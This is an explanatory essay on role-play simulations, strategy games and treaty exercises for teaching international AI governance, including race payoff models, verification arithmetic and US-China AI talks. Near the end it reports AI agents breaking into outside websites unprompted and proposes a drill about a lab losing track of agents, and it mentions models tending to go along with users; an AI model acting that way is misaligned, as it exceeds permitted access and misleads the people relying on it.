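# Simulations, strategy games and crisis exercises for teaching international AI governance

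## What these exercises are and what they are meant to teach

An AI governance exercise is a role-play in which people make decisions about artificial intelligence on behalf of governments, companies or international bodies. Teachers of policy, law and international affairs run these exercises to show students why states and laboratories push one another to go faster, and why an agreement to slow down is hard to reach and harder to keep. A facilitator, or game master, runs the session. The facilitator usually also decides what follows from the players' choices (adjudication) and leads the debrief, a discussion after play in which players learn about hidden moves and question the lessons.

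Prussian officers developed wargames in the late eighteenth century to teach strategy safely (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*), and the British army adopted them about a hundred years later. In the 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, adapted the wargame to diplomacy. Players argued out a government's policy, and referees ruled on what was feasible. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon ran its own political games. Model United Nations, in which students speak for member states and draft resolutions, developed separately, from the mock assemblies of the League of Nations that universities held between the world wars.

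### Three forms

In a negotiation simulation, each player or team represents a party with set interests and decides what to offer, what to refuse and whether to sign a common text. The exercise can take one class meeting or several days. The players themselves determine the main outcome, which is whether the parties agree to a text. Some designers also calculate what the text would achieve. In Climate Interactive's *World Climate Simulation*, participants play national leaders at a fictitious summit, and the C-ROADS computer model shows them the effect of their climate policies as they bargain.

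A strategy game runs over several turns. Each team has limited resources, such as money, researchers or computing power, and how it spends them changes the situation of every other team. Avin and colleagues' role-plays typically lasted four to eight turns, each standing for one or two years. Sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about governments and companies racing to build advanced AI, averaged roughly four and a half hours, based on the almost 200 hours over 43 sessions reported in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). Fixed rules, dice and the facilitator's judgement together determine the outcomes. Many strategy games also have a victory condition, a rule that defines when a team, or all teams together, has won or lost.

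A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal conducted through discussion. Participants play assigned roles, often the senior officials of one government, and decide what to recommend or order as a scenario unfolds in stages. The exercise usually takes hours. The facilitator decides the outcomes, sometimes in advance, since the next stage of the scenario may already be written. The shortest related format, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call a decision game, consists of one or two hours of prompts and questions, with either no adjudication or a choose-your-own-adventure script. Full-scale wargames, at the other extreme, run for days, take months or longer to plan, and need a "white cell", a group whose only role is to adjudicate.

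Writers use these terms loosely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues classify Intelligence Rising as a tabletop exercise, though its turns, resources and competing teams make it a strategy game under the division above. According to the Economics Network's *The Handbook*, a guide for university teachers, a simulation is also a game when students compete against one another or for a high score.

### From role brief to debrief

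Suppose an instructor divides twelve students into two governments and two AI companies for an afternoon. Each team gets a role brief describing who it is, what it wants, what it controls, and perhaps something the other teams don't know. Preparation matters more than it might seem, because most students have some idea of what a president can do but know very little about what the head of an AI laboratory does. Avin and colleagues tried meeting privately with each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand, and also tried asking players to read up on their roles.

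Play then repeats a cycle in which the teams negotiate, choose private actions, choose public ones, and hear from the facilitator how the world has changed. One company might announce a safety pledge while quietly moving half its researchers to a new model. The facilitator rolls dice to see whether the research succeeds, tells that company the result in private, and tells the other teams only what outsiders would notice. The next turn starts from there, and a rival may wonder why the company is publishing so few papers. Avin and colleagues want players to be realistic but not timid, so they suggest that about one action in ten be something the player considers 10% likely.

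*A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise* (Parson, 1996) describes a three-day trial of a negotiation exercise in which 25 officials, researchers and industry people formed teams for the European Union, Russia, China and the United States. Each morning the teams wrote proposals of one or two pages for a conference set in 2005 or 2020. They defended the proposals in plenary after lunch and spent the afternoon negotiating however they chose. By evening each team had to produce a statement of anything agreed internationally and candid instructions to its own officials on how to treat the agreement. This pairing is useful because a facilitator can compare the two documents to see how far each team intended to carry out what it had agreed.

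In the debrief, the facilitator reveals whatever was hidden, and the players judge how well they served their role's goals, which may have little to do with how well things turned out for the world. Avin and colleagues also have players record disagreements with the facilitator's rulings, as a check on the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. In his chapter *What Can You Learn from a Game?*, which the blog A Horse of Peas (2007) quotes at length, Parson treats the debrief as essential to learning, a time when participants test the game's insights against their own experience and may dispute its design.

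### Why two powers race

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer or state to go faster and spend less on safety because others may get there first. Two tables show two separate sources of that pressure. In both, powers A and B each choose to pace (hold back development and work on safety) or to race. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher is better.

The prisoner's dilemma is the harsher case:

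| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing gives A one more point in either case. The same is true for B, so both race and end with 2 when they could have had 3. Trust does not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because A would gain by racing even if it were certain that B would pace. A promise to pace is therefore worth little without an enforced penalty for breaking it.

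The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's story about hunters. All of them eat well if everyone helps to trap the stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied the story to arms and disarmament.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both sides now prefer mutual pacing to any other outcome. A does best to pace if B paces (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 1). Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will pace, and treat the payoffs as amounts rather than rankings. Pacing gives A an average of 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so A should pace whenever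 p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the averages are 1 + 2p for pacing and 2 + 2p for racing, so racing stays one point ahead however much A trusts B. In the stag hunt, then, the remedy is to give A good reason to believe that B is holding back.

Verification lets parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it makes punishment possible. If inspectors catch a lone racer with probability d and the penalty is F, cheating on a partner who paces yields 4 − dF, against 3 for keeping the agreement. The agreement therefore holds only if dF exceeds 1. With certain detection, F must exceed 1; with an even chance of detection, it must exceed 2; and with no detection, no penalty is large enough. In the stag hunt, nobody wants to cheat a partner who is cooperating, so inspection serves to raise p above the threshold. Jervis likewise argues that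 inspection devices relieve immediate worries and warn of danger. He also suggests breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated before much is at stake.

Enforcement does not remove the fear of being left behind. If B has already begun to race, A still prefers 2 to 1, so a penalty for cheating alone turns the prisoner's dilemma into something close to a stag hunt, in which both sides may still end up racing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets the same result from a much fuller model of two AI powers. A pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either side gains from cooperating, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Gan also accounts for the growth of computing power during a pause. With each month, a secret project would need less time to reach the frozen frontier,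 and the other side would have less time to respond. In the worked example, cooperation lasts through month 18.9, or month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. These dates rest on assumed payoffs and an illustrative calibration, so they are not forecasts, but a game of several turns lets students experience the shrinking window, which a four-cell table cannot show.

Researchers disagree about which table fits AI because they disagree about how good it would be to win alone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus a weighted measure of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone loses security immediately, while the harm from unsafe systems comes later. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the racers' premise that superintelligence, AI far beyond people at nearly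 all cognitive tasks, would bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that a technology that powerful would tempt rivals to attack before it was finished, would threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and would concentrate power at home so much that liberal democracy might not survive. Winning alone then looks worse than mutual restraint, and the race is a stag hunt, or in their words a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each for restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for the state left behind (their table makes sense only if the column player's payoff comes first). With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, which is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

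That conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 10. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) varies it. The key quantity is the harm a state attributes to losing control of superintelligence, relative to the benefit of a safe win. When that harm is low and the two sides are nearly level, racing is the only stable outcome. As it rises, the game becomes one of trust, and when it is very high, each side pauses regardless of what the other does. In a lopsided case, the leader pauses but the laggard does not, because it sees a chance to overtake. The preprint assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, and two of its authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Still, it rightly traces the disagreement to what governments believe about the danger. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI safety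 risks, instead divides the question by subject, treating capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

There are older doubts about the tables themselves. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the conflicts people use them to explain. Jervis notes that a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely is much more like a stag hunt, and that if a mutual race becomes the worst outcome for both sides, the game becomes "Chicken", where each tries to make the other back down. He also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the Persian–Afghan border. It compared three cases (Britain builds, Russia builds, both build) and favoured building, but omitted the case in which neither built.

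### What designers want students to learn

The tables show why designers' first stated aim is for students to feel the incentives as well as know them. Avin and colleagues want players to face hard strategic decisions in the first person and from a position of power. A student can work out in two minutes that racing dominates in a prisoner's dilemma, but a student playing a laboratory head who has just heard a rumour about a rival's secret project does not know which table applies.

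A second aim is to show participants the constraints that other actors face. The payoff tables treat a state as a single decision-maker with one choice, while the exercises split it into several actors. Avin and colleagues built their structured game around questions such as how companies weigh risky basic research against products that earn money sooner, and how far states will pay for the damage that their corporate champions cause. They acknowledge that their players hold powerful posts and that people with little power hardly appear in the game.

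Model United Nations and simulations like Climate Interactive's are obviously meant to give practice in negotiation, but not all exercises are. Parson wanted participants in the climate exercise to find options and consequences that current debate had missed, and he expressly ruled out practicing negotiation, predicting the future and advocating a policy as purposes. The usual argument for crisis exercises is that they give practice in deciding under uncertainty and time pressure. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* describes their spread through the schools that prepare young people for public service.

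Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that Intelligence Rising is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. The other aims are skills or habits of mind, but this one is a view about the world, so a student could play very well and remain unpersuaded. Only controlled studies can settle whether students reach any of these aims.

### When role-play suits a problem

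According to Avin and colleagues, Parson set out three conditions under which role-play suits a problem: key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents, the choices open to those agents are ambiguous or poorly known, and large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together. The underlying idea is that the stakes justify the expense and the problem is too complex for standard methods of analysis.

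AI governance easily meets the first condition, because neither the leader nor the laggard in AI development can work out the value of pausing without knowing how the other will respond. In Gan's model, the laggard initially gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so when the leader halts, the laggard also slows and needs twelve months to close a six-month gap.

The second condition holds for most of the subject. Governments have no settled set of measures for restraining AI. Declared computing power, chip counts, audits of data centres and limits on training runs are all proposals, and Avin and colleagues regard even the list of organisations that will matter as an open research question. The condition holds less well once an instructor has narrowed the problem to two states deciding whether to pause, which a payoff table can teach faster.

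On the third point, any working agreement would need at least governments, AI companies, chip makers and inspectors to act together, though they answer to different people. A role-play with several kinds of team has a clear advantage here over the two-player models, which leave out the companies.

Passing the test is better evidence that a game helps people explore a problem than that it teaches them about it. Parson thought simulation games were valuable mostly for creativity and fresh insight. He was doubtful about using them to teach decision makers the essentials of a complex problem, because that assumes that the game's structure contains true, important and lasting insights, and that the players do not already understand the problem better than the designers. His worry applies more strongly to students, who are less likely than ministers to notice when the structure is wrong.

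## Negotiating an AI agreement, in an international programme and in a single course

Simuvaction on AI brings university students from several countries together to act out a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative on responsible AI development. It takes months of online preparation and a week abroad. A teacher with two class meetings available needs something smaller, and the most useful models come from courses on environmental politics and social policy, where students have negotiated treaties on fossil fuels and landmines. Because all of these are negotiation simulations, the main things to examine are the text the students produce and what, if anything, the parties would give up by signing it.

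### Simuvaction on AI

Anne-Elisabeth Courrier leads the programme. She teaches public law at Nantes Université in France and works with the Center for Ethics at Emory University in Atlanta. The programme's name combines simulation, innovation and action. It grew out of her simulation of the European Council, where the heads of the EU's governments meet, for which the French higher education ministry gave her a teaching prize in 2017. Students in that simulation played heads of state, lobbyists and journalists, and Courrier kept those roles in the AI version. According to Emory Center for Ethics' *Simulation*, each edition takes 20 to 40 students. They pay no tuition, and in 2025 they had free shared rooms but paid for their own flights and most of their meals.

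The 2026 programme begins with online conferences from 12 January to 23 February, according to *Simuvaction on AI 2026*, a guide from Obvia, a Quebec research network that studies AI's effects on society. The content of these conferences is better documented for the 2022 edition, whose theme was AI and health disparities. According to Georgia Tech's *The Best Kind of Challenging*, students that year attended weekly two-hour video sessions for a month, with speakers from an AI company, a French government office for digital health, the American Red Cross and UNESCO. Two of the 25 students were training as nurse anaesthetists and knew nothing about AI beforehand, so they had a lot to learn from the lectures.

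Between 16 February and 21 March, overlapping the last conferences, students play government leaders, lobbyists or journalists. Each team invents a name, a banner and a logo, does research, meets a professional in the field and drafts a position paper. In 2022 the students worked in pairs, often across several time zones, while consulates, businesses and NGOs coached them. The position paper is the most valuable of these tasks for teaching, because it records what a team wanted before it met the other teams. An instructor can compare it with the final text and ask what the team gave up and what it gained.

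The students then travel to Versailles, outside Paris, where École Hexagone, a computing school, hosts them. They arrive on 22 March and spend the next two days on negotiation exercises. The simulation is on 25 March, a symposium follows on the 26th, and they leave on the 27th. In 2022 the simulation day had country flags, identity cards and microphones, and delegates had to ask for the floor. One student in the room of 25 people, who represented the United Kingdom, remembered having to take into account "the countries that are not present". Another said he had learned not to arrive at the final deliberations with a ready-made solution.

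The programme now ends with a seminar on 24 April, where students reflect on learning, leadership and civic engagement. The timetable in Emory Center for Ethics' *Simuvaction on AI 2025* ended on the day of departure. The seminar is an improvement, because a symposium with outside speakers is no substitute for a debrief. But four weeks is a long gap, and the listed themes concern the students' own development. The new timetable sets aside no time for teams to reveal their private goals or to ask whether the rules pushed them towards a particular result.

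The organisers say the programme lasts eight weeks, but Obvia's *Simuvaction on AI 2026*, the web announcement that accompanies the guide, mentions both eight weeks and twelve. By the published dates, nearly eleven weeks pass between the first conference and the journey home. A university that wants to award credit should use those dates.

Partners can also pay to enter players in the game. On the 2026 price list, a sponsor who gives 5,000 euros or dollars may enter two players on the simulation day, and one who gives 10,000 may enter three. Practitioners probably make the bargaining more realistic. But the exercise includes lobbyists among its roles, and some players may be there because an employer paid, so students should know which ones.

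### What the students sign, and what became of the GPAI

The students write, debate and vote on recommendations that are supposed to reflect the interests of all the parties. In 2025 they considered what to recommend if firms used AI devices and implants to make workers more productive while internet access and resources remained uneven across the world. The recommendations address one social problem and impose no obligations.

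The text of those proposals is hard to find. Obvia's *Simuvaction on AI*, an account of the 2025 meeting in Quebec City, lists the winners of seven awards, including one for "Best Role Embracement" and one for discernment, but none of the adopted recommendations. The winners came from teams that included the United States, the United Kingdom, Senegal and the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Without the text, an outsider cannot tell whether these teams traded concessions or settled on wording that nobody objected to.

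The body they were imitating has since changed. In July 2024 the GPAI merged its work with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) but kept its own name. In 2026 LIRAES, a research group at Université Paris Cité, described it as an initiative hosted by the OECD. It remains active, and took part with the OECD in the India AI Impact Summit 2026, according to *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory's activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*. According to CEMCA's *Bridging Student Insight with Governance Practice*, a manager from the GPAI's support centre in Tokyo chaired a panel at a satellite event on 18 February, where officials and educators responded to students' proposals on AI and discussed which were realistic. Student recommendations therefore have at least one route to people who work on policy, though discussion on a panel does not mean they will be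 adopted.

For a course about racing, the GPAI's membership matters more than its merger with the OECD. China was not a member at the time of the merger, so a faithful simulation of a GPAI meeting leaves out one of the two powers most people associate with an AI race. Delegations also give up little by agreeing. Voting for a recommendation on implants does not oblige them to halt a project or open a data centre to inspectors, and nobody gains by breaking a recommendation that is only advisory. Simuvaction seems well suited to practising drafting, coalition-building and speaking for a country one has never visited, but it gives students little sense of why a government might refuse to slow down.

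The organisers offer testimonials as evidence that the programme works. A former participant from Montreal calls it "a truly life-changing opportunity", and others say it taught them to negotiate or settled their plans for further study. The teaching prize went to the European Council version. None of the organisers' accounts includes a test of what students knew before and after, or a comparison with students who took an ordinary seminar. Such a comparison would be awkward to arrange, because professors select the participants and most must be willing to pay for a flight, so they would probably do well in a seminar too.

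### A treaty in two class meetings

Other student exercises on AI policy also produce only recommendations. At the two-day summit announced in CIVICA's *Student AI Summit 2026*, students from a network of European universities meet at Sciences Po in Paris, represent governments, technology companies and civil society, and draft recommendations on AI, misinformation and digital rights. Model United Nations conferences often debate lethal autonomous weapons, but committees that copy the UN General Assembly end with a resolution, which is also a recommendation. The plan in ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* is more ambitious, but it is more a tool for policymakers than a lesson. Government, industry, academic, civil society and military participants would negotiate under adversarial pressure, and the results would inform the drafting of real treaties.

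An instructor who wants students to draft a binding AI treaty can borrow the procedure from two classes on other subjects at Canadian universities. Students in one negotiated an end to fossil fuels, and students in the other negotiated the 1997 ban on landmines.

Amy Janzwood built the first of these simulations for Global Environmental Politics, an upper-year course of 150 students, with the help of an undergraduate who had already taken it. As she explains in McGill University's *Negotiating the future*, she started from a real letter in which 77 world leaders and Nobel laureates urged the United Nations to deal with fossil fuel production. The students had to respond with a treaty. She chose more than 35 delegations whose positions on a phase-out would clash, including states, NGOs, fossil fuel companies and news media, and assigned students to them at random. Students first had two weeks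 of classes on environmental treaties. They also got a guide, loosely based on Model UN, on how to write an opening statement, draft and amend a clause, and vote.

The negotiation filled two 80-minute classes. In the first, Janzwood opened the summit as UN Secretary-General and each delegation stated its position. The delegations then formed committees of like-minded parties to draft sections of the treaty. In the second, the committees finished their sections, and the whole class debated and amended the treaty clause by clause before a roll-call vote. She admits that the last part was rushed. Time was short because one-minute opening statements from 35 delegations take up nearly half of the first class.

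Janzwood's grading is worth copying. The exercise counted for 15% of the course, but she did not grade the negotiation itself, partly because she could hardly have watched 150 people. Groups wrote a position paper beforehand, and each student afterwards wrote a short reflection and assessed themselves and their peers. Grading the negotiation could also distort it, because if marks depend on reaching an agreement, students will reach one, and a delegation that ought to walk out will stay. Janzwood reports that students wrote about leadership, about how coalitions can stall a text as easily as advance it, and about how hard it is to balance states' interests. She presents these only as her impressions of her own students' reflections.

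A smaller example is a course at Carleton University in Ottawa, where Lama Mourad teaches Global Social Policy to graduate students of international affairs. She used to have students research a role and return with talking points, but she found this static because they could draw only on what they knew when they arrived. *Professor Enriches Classroom Negotiations Using Artificial Intelligence* (Kelly, 2026) describes Protocol 97, a platform Mourad created for re-enacting the negotiation of the Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines. People play some of the parties, and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, plays others. The platform also generates counter-arguments, lets students try out scenarios quickly and prompts them to reflect.

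After a summer pilot, all the students felt that they understood the treaty better, and many told Mourad that the exercise felt more like a real negotiation. They said that the AI parties changed position quickly and forced them to adapt. This is the teacher's summary of student opinion, and it includes neither the number of students nor a test of their understanding. Mourad also believes that the exercise gave students a clearer understanding of the other parties' positions, including those of parties that no group in the room represented. That last benefit should be tested properly, because small classes often have too few students to represent every party. Twelve students working in pairs make six delegations, and a treaty on AI would need more.

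A language model playing the missing delegations in an AI treaty exercise would have to improvise China's or India's bottom line, because a treaty on advanced AI has no historical record to draw on. The landmine case is easier because the Ottawa negotiations ended decades ago and left a full record of who wanted what. Models also tend to go along with the person they are talking to, which is a problem when a delegation is supposed to refuse. A points sheet with a minimum score the delegation must reach would help with both problems, provided the instructor publishes the sheet and the transcript in the debrief. There is also a conflict of interest, because Anthropic is one of the companies an AI treaty would regulate. Students could discuss whether it matters who built the model.

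*Step 4*, Frontline Associates' page for a global contest, describes a different use of AI. Teams negotiate over climate, migration and geopolitics with advice from AI assistants they have built themselves. This may be the safer arrangement for a class on AI governance, since students still make the hard choices.

### A bargain in points

Each delegation needs to know what it wants and how much, whoever plays it. Role briefs usually describe this in prose. Assigning points to possible outcomes makes these priorities precise and lets students check afterwards whether they could have reached a better deal.

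Suppose the class has two delegations negotiating over strict inspection of China's AI data centres and renewed Chinese access to advanced American chips. Each delegation gets a private score sheet on which leaving without a deal scores 0.

| | China's delegation | US delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict inspections | −2 | +6 |
| Renewed chip access | +7 | −3 |
| Both together | +5 | +3 |

If the class takes the issues one at a time, both proposals fail. China refuses inspections because it would lose 2 points, and the United States refuses to reopen chip sales because it would lose 3. If the class combines them, China gains 5 points and the United States gains 3. The trade works without China changing its view of inspections, because each side gives up something that matters less to it than what it receives.

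This affects how the class should be organised. Janzwood's committees each drafted one section of the treaty, which is sensible with 150 students and a single overriding aim. In the AI case, separate committees on inspections and chips would each report deadlock, and the delegations would miss a deal worth having for both sides. An instructor could run the exercise this way first, let it fail, and then allow the heads of delegation to bargain across issues. Students who have just seen both committees fail will quickly see the difference this makes.

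Even after the delegations find the package, they can still fight over its size. Let x be the share of chip access that the United States restores, from 0 to 1, in return for full inspections. China then gets 7x − 2 points and the United States gets 6 − 3x. The United States gains even at full access, and China gains if x is above 2/7, or about 29%, so any x above that is better for both than no deal. If the class thinks equal points are fair, x = 0.8 gives each side 3.6. But equal points are a scoring convention and weak evidence of fairness between the two countries, because one of China's points and one of America's do not measure the same thing.

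Since the sheets are private, players can gain by bluffing. If China claims that it would lose 6 points from inspections, it can insist that it needs at least 86% of chip access to break even, though 29% would do. If the United States claims that it would lose 8 points from giving chip access, it can say that 75% is the most it could give. These claims leave no possible deal, and both score 0 because each tried to get a larger share of 8 points. The debrief is the time to show the real sheets on the screen.

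### If inspections can be evaded

The analysis so far assumes that inspections work. If China can hide some of its computing, only a share q of the inspections is effective, and the United States gets only 6q from them. Hidden sites also spare China some intrusion, so inspections lower its payoff by only 2q. With full chip access, the package is worth 7 − 2q to China and 6q − 3 to the United States.

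| Share of inspections that works | China, full chip access | US, full chip access | Most chip access the US can grant without losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +5 | +3 | all of it |
| 75% | +5.5 | +1.5 | all of it |
| 50% | +6 | 0 | all of it |
| 25% | +6.5 | −1.5 | half |

The deal looks better to China as evasion gets easier, until the United States walks away. Below 50%, the United States loses by signing, and China's 6 or more points become 0. China's delegation therefore has its own reason to want inspections that the United States trusts. Students playing China often need some time to notice this, because offering inspectors better access looks like a concession, but the delegation gets the chips in exchange.

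Even with weak inspections, the two sides can reach a deal if chip access can be restored in part. The United States breaks even when x equals 2q, and China breaks even when x equals 2q/7, so a trade acceptable to both exists for any q above zero. If only a quarter of the inspections work, restoring 30% of chip access still gives China 1.6 points and the United States 0.6. Weak verification therefore justifies a small deal, which the two sides can enlarge as inspections prove reliable. However, China knows q, while the United States has to guess. If the United States guesses too high, it gives up too much chip access, and if it guesses too low, it turns down a good offer.

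China can also evade the agreement, and the United States can punish it by cutting off its chips. China gets 5 if it complies, 7 if it cheats and nobody notices, and 0 if it is caught early enough for the whole deal to collapse. If d is the chance that inspectors catch China cheating, complying is better when 7(1 − d) is less than 5, or when d is more than about 29%, so inspections could be good enough even if they miss most violations.

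That result depends on being able to take the chips back, but a government can only stop future shipments. It cannot repossess processors already running in a Chinese data centre. Suppose that China would keep half of the chips' benefit after being caught. Cheating then yields 7 − 3.5d, and the inspectors need to catch it 57% of the time. If the hidden project is worth another 3 points while it stays secret, the threshold is 50% even if China loses all the benefit of the chips when caught. A student on the US team may propose renting out computing power instead of selling chips, since rented access can be cut off.

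The +7 is the weakest number on the sheet, and students can use recent news to challenge it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia processor that Chinese buyers can get under licence, and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips. China also has other ways to get computing power. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting data centres abroad and another 7% through smuggling. If renewed legal access is worth only 1 point to Beijing, the package is worth −1 and China should refuse it.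 In November 2026, however, the United States also imposed new curbs that cover overseas rental, and if Washington enforces them, legal access becomes more valuable again. An instructor could hand out these reports between the first and second class and let each delegation revise its sheet.

Pairing chips with safety measures is fairly realistic. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, US and Chinese trade negotiators now coordinate most of the two governments' AI talks, which are likely to focus on export controls and the governance of models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise lists the relationship between the dialogue and chip controls among the issues that need settling. China also has export controls to bargain with. After the November curbs, its Commerce Ministry complained that they broke the two leaders' understanding,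 but it extended a pause on its own controls on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony. Critical minerals would make a good third row for the table.

### Clauses to argue over

A points sheet gives students goals but no treaty text, and few students can draft a verification clause from nothing in 80 minutes. Janzwood's class started from a letter, and a class on AI can start from a finished draft agreement. In 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards the race to superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a proposed international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing power goes into training an AI system, and the parties would track AI chips to check compliance. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer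 or makes the agreement harder to verify.

Because the draft's position is strong, it works best as a text for delegations to amend. The limit on training connects directly to the points example, since inspectors look for chips and no register lists the smuggled ones. The research ban will probably lead to the better argument. Inspectors can count the processors in a building, but they would struggle to find an idea for cheaper training written in a notebook, and students who represent universities or companies will ask who decides what counts as dangerous. Students who represent a state well behind the leaders may ask why they should accept a freeze while the leaders keep the systems they already have. The exercise should also include the sceptics' case. MIRI's draft rests on the premise that the danger is great enough to justify halting a profitable industry, and a delegation whose government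 rejects that premise has no reason to sign, however good the inspections.

The summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026 produced shorter and less finished texts. Bessent had led the American side in talks in the middle of that month. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, called them the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described them as candid exchanges within broader consultations on trade and the economy.

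The White House and China's State Council then published separate versions of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) quotes both. In the American text, the two countries have established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and will set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" but is otherwise nearly the same. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the term, but it does not appear in the quoted passages of the Chinese text.

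This is excellent classroom material, partly because two delegations can read both versions in five minutes and then try to write a single one. Someone on the Chinese side should ask whether an "SI incident" covers an ordinary chatbot or only a machine far more capable than people, since MIRI and most researchers use "superintelligence" for the second. The delegations also need to define "incident". Berkowitz points out that neither government has made clear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP interviewed for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would sit at each end of the line.

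When American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings regards as a warning for the new talks. A teacher can reproduce the mismatch by giving one delegation two engineers and the other two diplomats, then asking them to agree on a definition of a dangerous model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a follow-up, an endorsement by the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Most classroom treaties have the same flaw. Students will, for example, create an inspectorate without saying who staffs it.

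The next summit, in Shenzhen in November, gave the class no text at all to work with. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. The agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They have also yet to say which operations count or how much human involvement is enough. Students could draft a clause on each of these points. Verification looks particularly hard here, because an inspector can count chips, but it is not obvious how one would establish that an officer thought about a machine's recommendation before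 approving it.

The real dialogue is modest compared with a student treaty. It commits the two governments to exchange views and open a line of communication, but it includes no limits on development, inspections or penalties. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of the technology. The two governments show no sign of attempting the kind of full treaty that a class can adopt in two afternoons, so the debrief should cover why it was so easy for the students. The usual explanations are that nobody in the class had to face voters or a legislature, the delegations had only a few issues to trade, and students like to finish things.

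There is still a good argument for practising on the modest version. In summer 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into outside websites without being told to. With those events in mind, Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP, wrote that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. An instructor can test this once the delegations have signed their clause on incidents. The Chinese team learns that software from an American laboratory is inside a power company's network. A few minutes later, the American team learns from a journalist that the laboratory lost track of some agents over the weekend. Both teams then have to use the channel exactly as they wrote it, and they find out whether the text specifies who should call, what they must disclose, and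 what the other side is entitled to check.

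## Intelligence Rising, a race between governments and companies

Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, representing the governments of the United States and China and one technology company from each country. Laboratories keep working while the teams negotiate, so with each turn spent on a draft agreement, someone moves closer to the technology it would restrict, perhaps in secret. In a negotiation simulation, by contrast, failure to agree on a treaty leaves the simulated world unchanged unless the instructor adds a crisis.

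### From free play to fixed rules

The game grew out of a role-play in July 2017 between Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and Shahar Avin, who was visiting from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. According to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's page on the game, that first attempt "did not end well".

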